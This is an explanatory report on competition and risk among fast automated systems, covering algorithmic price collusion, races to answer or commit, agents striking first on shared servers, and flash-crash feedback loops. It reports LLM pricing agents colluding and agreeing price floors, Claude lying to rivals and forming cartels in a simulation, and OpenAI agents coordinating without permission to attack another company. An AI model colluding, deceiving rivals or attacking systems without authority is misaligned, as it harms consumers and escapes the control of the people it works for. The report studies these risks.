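Prices can also end up higher without coordination when some sellers reprice faster than others. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) recorded the prices of seven brands of allergy drugs every hour for about 18 months at five large US online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fast retailers changed their prices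 for the same product more often than usual over the next three days.

The slow seller knows that a fast rival will respond to any price it sets. A price cut would win it few customers, so it has less reason to make one. Suppose each of two sellers sells 100 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's, and the goods cost them nothing. If both set prices at the same moment, each charges $33.33 and earns $2,222. If the slow seller commits to a price for the week and the fast one then responds, the slow seller charges $35.71 and earns $2,232, while the fast one charges $33.93 and earns $2,302. Both prices rise without any promises, threats or punishment.

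Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to their data. It implies that the differences in speed raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10% compared with a market where all retailers set prices simultaneously. Those figures are less certain than the price gaps, because nobody observed the same five retailers setting prices simultaneously. The gaps may partly reflect differences between the retailers other than speed.

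### German petrol stations

The best field evidence on pricing software comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German stations after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. There is no public record of which stations bought it, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two abrupt changes in its behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals, happened within four weeks of each other. To avoid attributing the effects of good management to the software, they based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

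*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarises the final results, reports that adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted it, but didn't rise if only some did. Better forecasting can't easily explain this pattern, because it should help a station whatever its neighbours use. When every station in a market had the software, stations became more likely to respond to a price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

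In the 2021 version of their study, Assad and colleagues found that the increase in margins took about a year to appear, which suggests that the software had to learn this behaviour. Earlier simulations used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each price earns in each situation. They needed about a million steps to learn to collude, which would take about 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, at least in some runs.

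Assad and colleagues inferred who used the software, and they stress that they know of no direct evidence of illegal conduct by any station or vendor. Even so, the results match the lamp example well, where undercutting is no longer profitable once every rival responds immediately.

### AI agents that set prices

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game in which three to eight language-model agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public board that listed them.

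Evidence of collusion depends on how high prices are, not just on whether they match, because sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price if they compete hard. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured this in markets with four sellers that couldn't send messages but saw one another's prices for the past 20 rounds. The sellers were small, cheap models with little or no reasoning. Groups of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying, though those who still bought paid the high prices.

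Adding competitors doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with two to five patient sellers based on DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% above it with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Differences between sellers also helped customers. With two sellers, the markup fell from 22% to 10% when one cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to data on its rival's prices. Mixing models from different vendors is a weaker safeguard. In Lee's experiment, markets that combined Gemini with another model were more collusive than expected from the single-model results, and only a market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

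### Why cutting messages may not be enough

In one experiment, removing the message channel seemed to help buyers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded metal worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers. The average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could message each other and $87.71 when they couldn't, but with ten sessions of each kind, the gap could be due to chance. The sellers who could message each other also earned less in total, $451 compared with $613, which implies that they lost many sales by asking for higher prices.

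Messages matter most when sellers must negotiate a complicated deal, as the airlines did across hundreds of routes. With a single product, sellers can use the price itself to propose a deal, accept one or threaten a rival. If agents can still see each other's prices, a ban on messages removes only one way for them to collude.

Slowing AI systems down has limits too. In the lamp example, even a shop whose rival takes a full day to respond loses by undercutting if the lower price lasts more than 48 days. Since 2001, Western Australia has allowed petrol stations to change their prices only once a day, all at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) notes that most academic studies of the rule found higher prices and tacit collusion (collusion without an explicit agreement).

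Conjeaud and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that updated their prices at random moments, varying how often those moments coincided and what each seller could see of the other's price. Sellers that knew only their rival's average price since their own last update learned to collude only if they usually updated together. Sellers that could see their rival's current price colluded no matter how rarely they updated together.

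Language models show a similar contrast. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high if they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that revised their strategy only every 25 or 50 rounds, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. The second design also changed other things, including how the agents expressed their prices, so it doesn't show how much the slower pace contributed. Still, together with the Australian rule, these results suggest that regulators should worry at least as much about what sellers can see as about how fast they can act.

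### Separating collusion from honest coordination

Agents also coordinate in unwanted ways outside pricing. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated without permission during an evaluation in 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face. But the same ability lets agents divide up a search for security flaws or keep a shared server from overloading. Anderson wants agents that can do such things without secretly colluding, and warns that training against one failure can cause another. Claude lied to rivals and formed cartels in a business simulation after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training and training for business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either.

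The airline settlement shows how a rule can separate the two kinds of coordination by their purpose and effect. It banned first ticket dates and codes that linked fares, but still let airlines publish fares that people could buy, advertise the end of a sale to the public, and talk to each other to set the price of a joint ticket. The Department of Justice said the ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time, so passengers could hardly rely on them as warnings of coming changes. The settlement also limited the speed of communication by barring ATP from sending fare changes to airlines before it sent them to booking systems, or more often than at least one of those systems updated its fares.

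Purpose is harder to establish when sellers never exchange a message. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm breaks no competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, because authorities look for communication between competitors. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that algorithms can also harm consumers in competitive markets, where there is no collusion to prosecute. Regulators could look at effects instead. Clark and Ershov suggest testing an algorithm in simulated markets before firms use it, and flagging it if it punishes price cuts to keep prices high.

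Warning pricing agents seems to lower prices less than changing what the agents earn. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor that priced at random lowered them further. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, a warning about monitoring lowered the average price to $86.24, but the average rose to $96.16 when a message from the chief executive also demanded high margins.

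Damages also have to be charged to the right firms. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents raised prices the most but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. A rule that fined only the seller that raised prices the most would miss the sellers that profited most.

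## Races to answer, commit or strike first

The two lamp shops profited because both could respond within a second, and neither had to be faster than the other. In other contests, speed helps only if the rival is slower. Faster links for everyone shorten every deal, while being faster than a rival changes who gets the deal.

Two hypothetical suppliers, A and B, compete for orders that bring in $100 a day. If one answers customers first, it wins 90% of the orders. If they are equally quick, they split the orders evenly. A fast agent costs $30 a day more than a slow one. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

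| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is slow** | 50, 50 | 10, 60 |
| **A is fast** | 60, 10 | 20, 20 |

Each supplier earns more with a fast agent whatever the other does, so both buy one and earn $20 instead of $50. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the suppliers, although customers get quicker answers. The problem goes away if customers compare offers, because a fast agent pays for itself only if answering first wins more than 80% of the orders.

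Suppliers may also make worse decisions when they race to answer, since the race favours settings that use the least reasoning. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested language models on simulated high-frequency trading and a fighting game, and found that success depended on balancing speed against answer quality. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in financial markets, concludes that faster decisions can matter more than modest gains in accuracy when opportunities are brief.

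### A market where the first offer wins

The clearest evidence that AI agents reward speed comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market that Microsoft published in October 2025. Each customer and each business had its own agent. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, sent questions to restaurants, received proposals with items and prices, and accepted one by paying for it. It was told to meet every requirement at the lowest price. A second version had building contractors instead of restaurants. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

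Bansal and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. Some of the better models came close to the best possible result for customers when they could choose from the three best-matching businesses.

The agents did much worse at comparing offers that arrived one after another. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal. GPT-4.1 was the most open to later offers, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold, but in this case it was only 4.5-fold.

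A business's position in the directory mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, regardless of position. So these models could compare options they saw together, but tended to stop looking once they had an acceptable offer.

A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these percentages don't show how much worse the first offer could be before an agent turned it down. Another test suggests that the habit can harm customers. When the agents got 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them, but they didn't test this explanation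 separately.

All of these are 2025 models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test of arrival order with the models of late 2026, though newer studies cover parts of the question. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between New York hotels shown side by side. Five small, weak models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 generally responded to the hotels' features. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents had a strong bias towards whatever came first. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash haggled instead of accepting the first price, but gave the seller nearly all of the gain. There was only one seller, so the benchmark didn't test whether the models would wait for a second seller.

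Training may help agents avoid committing too early. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that faced three buyers with similar opening bids, from $9.00 to $10.50. Before training, it pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50 and never found out that another could pay $40.11. After training, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three before choosing whom to pursue, and in one run a buyer with a large budget responded by raising its bid from $10.45 to $18.00.

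Making the first offer can also affect the price when agents do compare offers. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer acted as an anchor. When a seller opened with a high price, buyers' opening bids clustered around it, although the rules let them bid any amount.

### Stock market races

Firms in financial markets have spent years competing for small leads in speed. When the price of a share index moves in Chicago, prices on other exchanges are briefly out of date. The fastest trader can buy at an old price before the seller cancels the offer, a practice traders call latency arbitrage.

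Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021; journal version 2022), using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 days in 2015. The messages included failed orders, which ordinary trading records leave out, so the researchers could see who had lost each race and by how much.

Trading firms raced to trade a typical large British company's shares 537 times a day, about once a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

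An average race was worth only about £2. But traders who post prices expect to lose some of these races, and they make up for it by offering everyone slightly worse terms. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 50 cents per $10,000 traded, and they calculate that eliminating the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. Extrapolating from London, they estimate that the races are worth roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, though other assumptions give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

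Traders used to measure their leads in thousandths of a second. They became about a thousand times faster, but the races continued, because a trader's profit depends on being ahead of the others. Exchanges also process orders one at a time, so one trader gets the prize even if all of them react at the same moment with the same equipment. (Batch auctions, which collect orders and process them together, would change that.)

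Language-model agents are far too slow for these races, but they could create similar races over seconds. If customers' agents take the first acceptable offer, suppliers have the same incentive to respond fastest as traders on an exchange that serves the first order. But here a customer can fix the problem alone, by telling an agent to wait for three offers.

### Binding oneself first

An agent can also race to limit its own choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve to survive.

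Bargaining can work the same way. The buyer and seller from earlier have $20 to divide, and each can settle for an even split or insist on $15. The seller's payoff comes first.

| | Buyer settles | Buyer insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller settles** | 10, 10 | 5, 15 |
| **Seller insists** | 15, 5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a buyer and a seller would gain $20 between them from a trade, and their AI agents are negotiating how to split it. If the seller's agent can prove that it will never take less than $15, the buyer does best to accept the remaining $5. The buyer's agent could make the same commitment, so each agent wants to commit first. If both commit before hearing from the other, there is no deal and they lose the whole $20.

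Let q be the chance that the other side has already bound itself, or is about to. An agent that insists gets 15(1 − q) on average, and one that settles gets 10(1 − q) + 5q. Insisting is better if q is below one half. Two agents that each put q at 40% would therefore both insist, and both would get nothing.

Fast messages make clashing commitments rarer if the agents commit at unrelated times. If each agent commits at a random moment within the same hour and news of a commitment takes half an hour to reach the other, they clash 75% of the time. If the news takes 20 seconds, they clash about 1% of the time. But the advantage of being first pushes both agents to commit at the very start, perhaps before they have met, and if both do, they will clash however fast the channel is.

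Software makes the danger greater because a principal can write a rule into an agent's code and show the code to others, whereas people find it hard to convince others that they will never change their minds. The rules may clash even if neither principal is greedy. Suppose two firms have to divide the profits of a joint project to which one contributed 60% of the money. One firm programs its agent to accept only equal shares, and the other to accept only shares in proportion to the investment. The two agents can never agree, even though each rule is reasonable.

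The outcome of these races depends on who learns of whose commitment, which may have little to do with who committed first. An agent that can predict that its rival will insist has to adapt to that prediction, even if the rival hasn't sent a message yet. A slow, stubborn agent can therefore beat a fast one that thinks ahead. The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid this by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution can keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

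### Ways out of a commitment race

Rushing to commit can be less dangerous if the commitment is conditional. An agent could promise to settle if the other agent commits to settling, and to insist otherwise. If both make this promise at the same time, both can settle. If only one makes it, the other gets $10 by settling and nothing by insisting. But a conditional promise still clashes with an unconditional demand the other agent has already made.

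Agents must also be able to read each other's promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional schemes require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that their systems may be incompatible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which programs reached strange or unstable outcomes even though they could read each other. It also cites experiments in which language models in such games both cooperated and deceived.

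An agent can also remove the reward for bullying by sometimes refusing a bad deal. If the other side demands $15 when $10 would be fair, the agent accepts with a probability just under two thirds. The demand then earns slightly less than $10 on average, so the other side would have done better to ask for $10. Honest disagreements about what is fair ruin far fewer deals than under a rule that rejects every unfair offer, because the agent needs to refuse a demand for $11 only a little over 9% of the time. This policy requires commitment too, since an agent that faces a demand it can't change always earns more by giving in.

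Making clashes less costly can leave both sides worse off. If an arbitrator gives each side $4 after a clash instead of nothing, insisting is the better choice as long as q is below five sixths, compared with one half before. If both sides insist just often enough that neither can do better by changing, each earns $5.83 on average with the arbitrator and $7.50 without. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes research on "safe Pareto improvements", which restrict commitments in ways guaranteed not to harm any party, a standard this arbitrator would not meet.

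Fast communication helps most if commitments don't take effect immediately. Two agents could announce their demands, wait an hour, and then each confirm or withdraw its own in light of the other's. At medium effort, they could exchange 176 messages in that hour and discover that their ideas of fairness conflict while they can still withdraw their demands. People might need months to exchange that many messages, so they have more reason to skip the waiting period. But if an agent can bind itself to confirm its demand whatever happens, the race to commit moves to before the announcement.

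### Striking first out of fear

Two sides can also race to attack out of fear, even though both prefer peace. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other will shoot first, and each knows the other has the same fear.

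The same situation could arise between two AI agents with administrator rights on a shared machine. If they leave each other alone, each earns $100. An agent that locks the other out by surprise earns only $50, because it loses the benefits of the other's work, and the victim loses $50. If both strike at the same time, both get nothing.

Let P be an agent's estimate of the chance that the other will strike. Striking earns 50(1 − P) on average, and holding back earns 100(1 − P) − 50P. Striking is better if P is above 50%.

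In Schelling's general version, peace is worth 1, a surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0. Striking earns h(1 − P) and holding back earns (1 − P) − hP. The term hP appears on both sides and cancels out, so a side strikes if

P > 1 − h.

If a surprise attack is worth 90% as much as peace, a 10% suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to justify striking first. If an attack is worth only 20% as much, the suspicion has to exceed 80%. If it is worth more than peace, striking first is the better choice even without any fear of being attacked.

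Schelling found that small fears of attack don't feed on each other without limit when both sides calculate and know the basic risks. Say each agent has a 20% chance of striking by mistake. In the server example, holding back is then worth $64 on average and striking $40, so neither strikes on purpose. If one agent's chance of a mistake rises to 80%, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first strikes on purpose because it expects that. Fears can still build up gradually if each side responds to danger by making its alarm more sensitive, because a more sensitive alarm also triggers more attacks by mistake.

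### When talking can lower the fear

A fast channel can prevent a strike if it lowers P below 1 − h. This works best when the suspicion comes from a misunderstanding. If one agent restarts a service and briefly cuts off the other, it can send an explanation and a log within seconds to show that this wasn't an attack. Schelling noted that if the burglar and the householder could check each other's understanding, they could informally agree not to shoot. When the basic risks are low enough for peace, neither would have reason to break that agreement.

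A bare promise of peace is weaker evidence than a message that only a peaceful agent would want to send, such as proof that it has given up its right to disable other accounts. An agent planning a surprise attack would also promise peace.

Talk alone can't remove the incentive to strike first when there is a real danger of accidents. If each agent has an 80% chance of striking by mistake, both prefer to strike even after they have fully explained themselves. Schelling wrote that only a binding agreement could then keep the peace, and that the agents would need a forced delay to have time to reach one.

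### Whether a reply fits before the harm

The need for a delay suggests comparing how long a message takes with how long a harmful action takes. The useful number is the time from the first visible sign of an attack until nobody can stop it, divided by the time each message takes. This comparison is inferred from the models and timings above and is not an established finding.

| Who, and what harm | Time to stop it | Time per message | Messages that fit |
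|---|---|---|---|
| People, a supply cutoff | 7 days | 1 day | 7 |
| Agents, an immediate lockout | 1 second | 20 seconds | 0 |
| The same, eight times faster | 1 second | 2.6 seconds | 0 |
| Agents, a lockout with 10 minutes' notice | 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 29 |
| Agents, a lockout with an hour's notice | 1 hour | 20 seconds | 176 |

If messages and actions both become ten times faster, the two sides can still exchange the same number of messages before one of them acts. If only messages speed up, they have more chances to clear up a mistake. If automation speeds up actions more than messages, they have fewer chances, even though they communicate faster than before. When there is no time for a reply, each agent has to rely on its prior beliefs, and it strikes if its suspicion of the other side exceeds 1 − h.

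Time to exchange messages can prevent an attack only if the victim can see the attack coming, the messages are believable, and the attacker can stop. A slow action can even be dangerous if the other side can act quickly. Suppose agent A needs an hour to prepare to lock agent B out, while B can lock A out in a second. They could talk while A prepares, but B could also strike as soon as it notices the preparations. Both sides' actions therefore have to take a long time compared with the time the agents need to talk.

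Nobody seems to have tested this idea by varying message time and action time separately. The delay experiment with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't settle it, because those agents couldn't send messages. A direct test could let pairs of agents lock each other out, and vary both the notice period before a lockout takes effect and the speed of the agents' messages. If the reasoning is right, faster messages should prevent few lockouts when they take effect immediately, and more when they take several minutes.

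Agents can also lower h, the value of a surprise attack. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should pay for it, because otherwise they can't do business. On a shared server, an agent might likewise gain by paying for its rival's backups, because a rival that can recover from a lockout in seconds has less to fear and so less reason to strike first.

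## Feedback loops between fast systems

Fast systems can also do serious harm without any of them intending it, if each one reacts to the others' reactions. A lockout, by contrast, happens because one agent decides to attack.

Suppose bad news makes every agent in a large group of traders sell 10 shares. Each agent also takes the others' selling as a bad sign and sells a fraction λ of the average amount the others sold. If λ is 0.6, each agent sells 10 shares, then 6, then 3.6, and so on. Its total T is the 10 shares it sold because of the news plus the λT it sold because of the others. So T = 10 + λT, which gives T = 10/(1 − λ), or 25 shares, 2.5 times the first reaction.

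| λ | Total sold per agent | Reactions until 90% of the total | At 20 seconds per reaction | At one day per reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 1 | 20 seconds | 1 day |
| 0.6 | 25 | 4 | 80 seconds | 4 days |
| 0.9 | 100 | 21 | 7 minutes | 3 weeks |
| 1 or more | no limit | – | – | – |

When λ is 1, each round of selling is as large as the last, and when λ is above 1, each round is larger. At λ = 1.2, each agent would have sold about 2,700 shares after 21 reactions, if it owned that many.

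In this simple model, speed changes how soon the agents reach the total but not how large it is. Speed matters most when λ is 1 or more, because the selling then continues until the agents run out of shares or someone steps in. People who take a day for each reaction have three weeks to notice the problem before the 21st reaction, while agents that react in 20 seconds reach that point in seven minutes.

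Groups of similar agents tend to have a higher λ. A group's λ is the average of its members' λs, so agents that buy when others sell can offset agents that follow the crowd. If half the agents sell 0.8 shares for every share other agents sell, and the other half buy 0.4, the group's λ is 0.2 and the loop multiplies a shock by 1.25. If all the agents are copies of the first kind, λ is 0.8 and the loop multiplies the shock by 5.

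Similarity can also make the first shock larger. If 100 agents misjudge a headline independently, each by about 10 shares in either direction, most of the errors cancel and the average is off by about one share. If they all run on one model and make the same mistake, the average is off by 10.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, distinguishes two dangers. The first is that a shared model exposes all the agents to the same fault, and adding more agents doesn't dilute that risk. The second is that the agents' responses to each other multiply the harm, especially when each agent defers heavily to its peers. If agents defer more under stress, they can start moving together even without a shared shock. The paper uses made-up parameters, so it shows how such a system could behave but not how close real markets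 are to the danger.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained either movement. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September (the second report listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that account at length and also analyzes every trading account in the market where the crash began.

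That market trades the E-mini, an electronic contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Prices were already unusually volatile, and buyers were becoming scarce. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Two earlier orders of similar size had taken five hours or more, but this one took about 20 minutes.

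High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, were among the first to buy. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. According to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before 2:45:28, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

This passing around could make the selling program speed up, because the program counted every trade as volume, whether the contract had found a lasting buyer or was still changing hands. Suppose every contract it sold changed hands five times within a minute. Each sale would then add five to the market's volume, and the program would respond by selling 0.45 more contracts in the next minute, giving a λ of 0.45. If each contract changed hands 12 times, λ would be 1.08, and the program would sell faster every minute until it had nothing left to sell. These figures are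 invented, but they show how a limit that looks cautious, such as 9% of volume, can fail when other machines inflate the volume.

By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Other traders had bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the price drop to the stock market. Orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

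Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts traded in much the same pattern while prices fell as on the three previous days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so the two groups could absorb only a small part of an order to sell 75,000. The high-frequency traders contributed to the crash without having to panic or change their strategy. Shortly before trading stopped, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

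At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and trading then resumed with an auction. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier level. Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

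### What people still dispute about the crash

The order was very large compared with the gap between investors' selling and buying. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that, while prices fell, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the E-mini, and less than 9% while the program was running. But trading volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb, because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands.

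In 2015, US authorities blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. In another study called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined all the orders as well as the completed trades. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, and they consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Their data fit the earlier official explanation better, although they can't rule out that some trading program reacted to his orders.

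A third explanation puts more weight on the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini gets cheaper than the shares it represents, traders buy it and sell the shares until the prices line up again. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in a single market. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a similar pattern among individual shares: the first to diverge in price between exchanges were also the first to crash. A breakdown in the links between markets could have happened alongside the selling loop and made it worse.

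The cause of the recovery is uncertain too. CME Group credits the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late, with delays growing to 90 seconds. Shortly after the pause, the reporting system began to label these trades as delayed, and prices recovered. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, and returned once they knew which ones were old. The pause may also have made this labeling possible.

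### Trading agents in a simulated market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first tested how three language models trade, then put hundreds of agents that traded the same way into one simulated market.

In the first part, each model managed 300 shares in a company and saw its recent share prices. In half the cases, the model also saw a fake, unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When a model sold, it nearly always sold all 300 shares.

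The models differed much more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek often sold after a large price fall if its shares were already worth less than it had paid. Gemini sometimes did the same, but it also bought after price falls if it had only just acquired its shares.

The simulated market ran for an hour and traded one share with a true value of $100. Some traders always bought below $100 and sold above it, which pushed the price back towards $100. Each AI agent made a decision every 240 seconds, because the most widely used open-source trading agent took at least that long in Wang and Saxena's tests. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents.

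| Shock | No AI agents | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Moderate sell order | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Sell order like the one in 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The headline caused crashes without a feedback loop, because the agents all reacted to it the same way and sold everything within one four-minute cycle, faster than the other traders could buy. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used.

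The sell orders set off a loop, because the first fall in price caused more selling. The moderate order led to a crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% with 300. Gemini agents bought part of the dip, so it took 600 of them to cause a crash in 58% of runs and 800 to cause one in 92%. Luna agents didn't change the outcome of either order, however many there were. They ignored price changes, so their λ was zero and they couldn't amplify a fall, though they could start a crash by selling on a headline.

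Faster agents made the loop stronger. In the crash like the one in 2010, prices fell 17.3% when the 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 240 seconds, 24.6% at 120 seconds and 35.9% at 60 seconds. Speed affected only the timing in the simple model above, but here it also affected the size, because the other traders could buy only so many shares per second and faster agents decided again before those traders had absorbed the last round of selling. The agents multiplied the original fall by 1.9 at 240 seconds and by 3.9 at 60 seconds, equivalent to λ values of 0.47 and 0.74.

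Mixing all three models helped somewhat. The large crash deepened to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, mainly because a third of the agents behaved like Luna. But after the headline, 200 mixed agents still caused a crash in 92% of runs, since all three models reacted to it in the same way. Staggering the agents' decisions worked better. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents did so in 97%.

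### Limits that stopped the crashes

Wang and Saxena then tried three safeguards. The first froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. The second capped the size of each agent's position and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The third let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table shows the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

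| Safeguard | Fake headline | Moderate sell order | Sell order like the one in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking sources stopped the false alarm but had no effect on the loop, because agents that reacted to prices weren't relying on the headline. The freeze worked against all three shocks, but the agents' own trades sometimes triggered it when nothing was wrong. In calm periods, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

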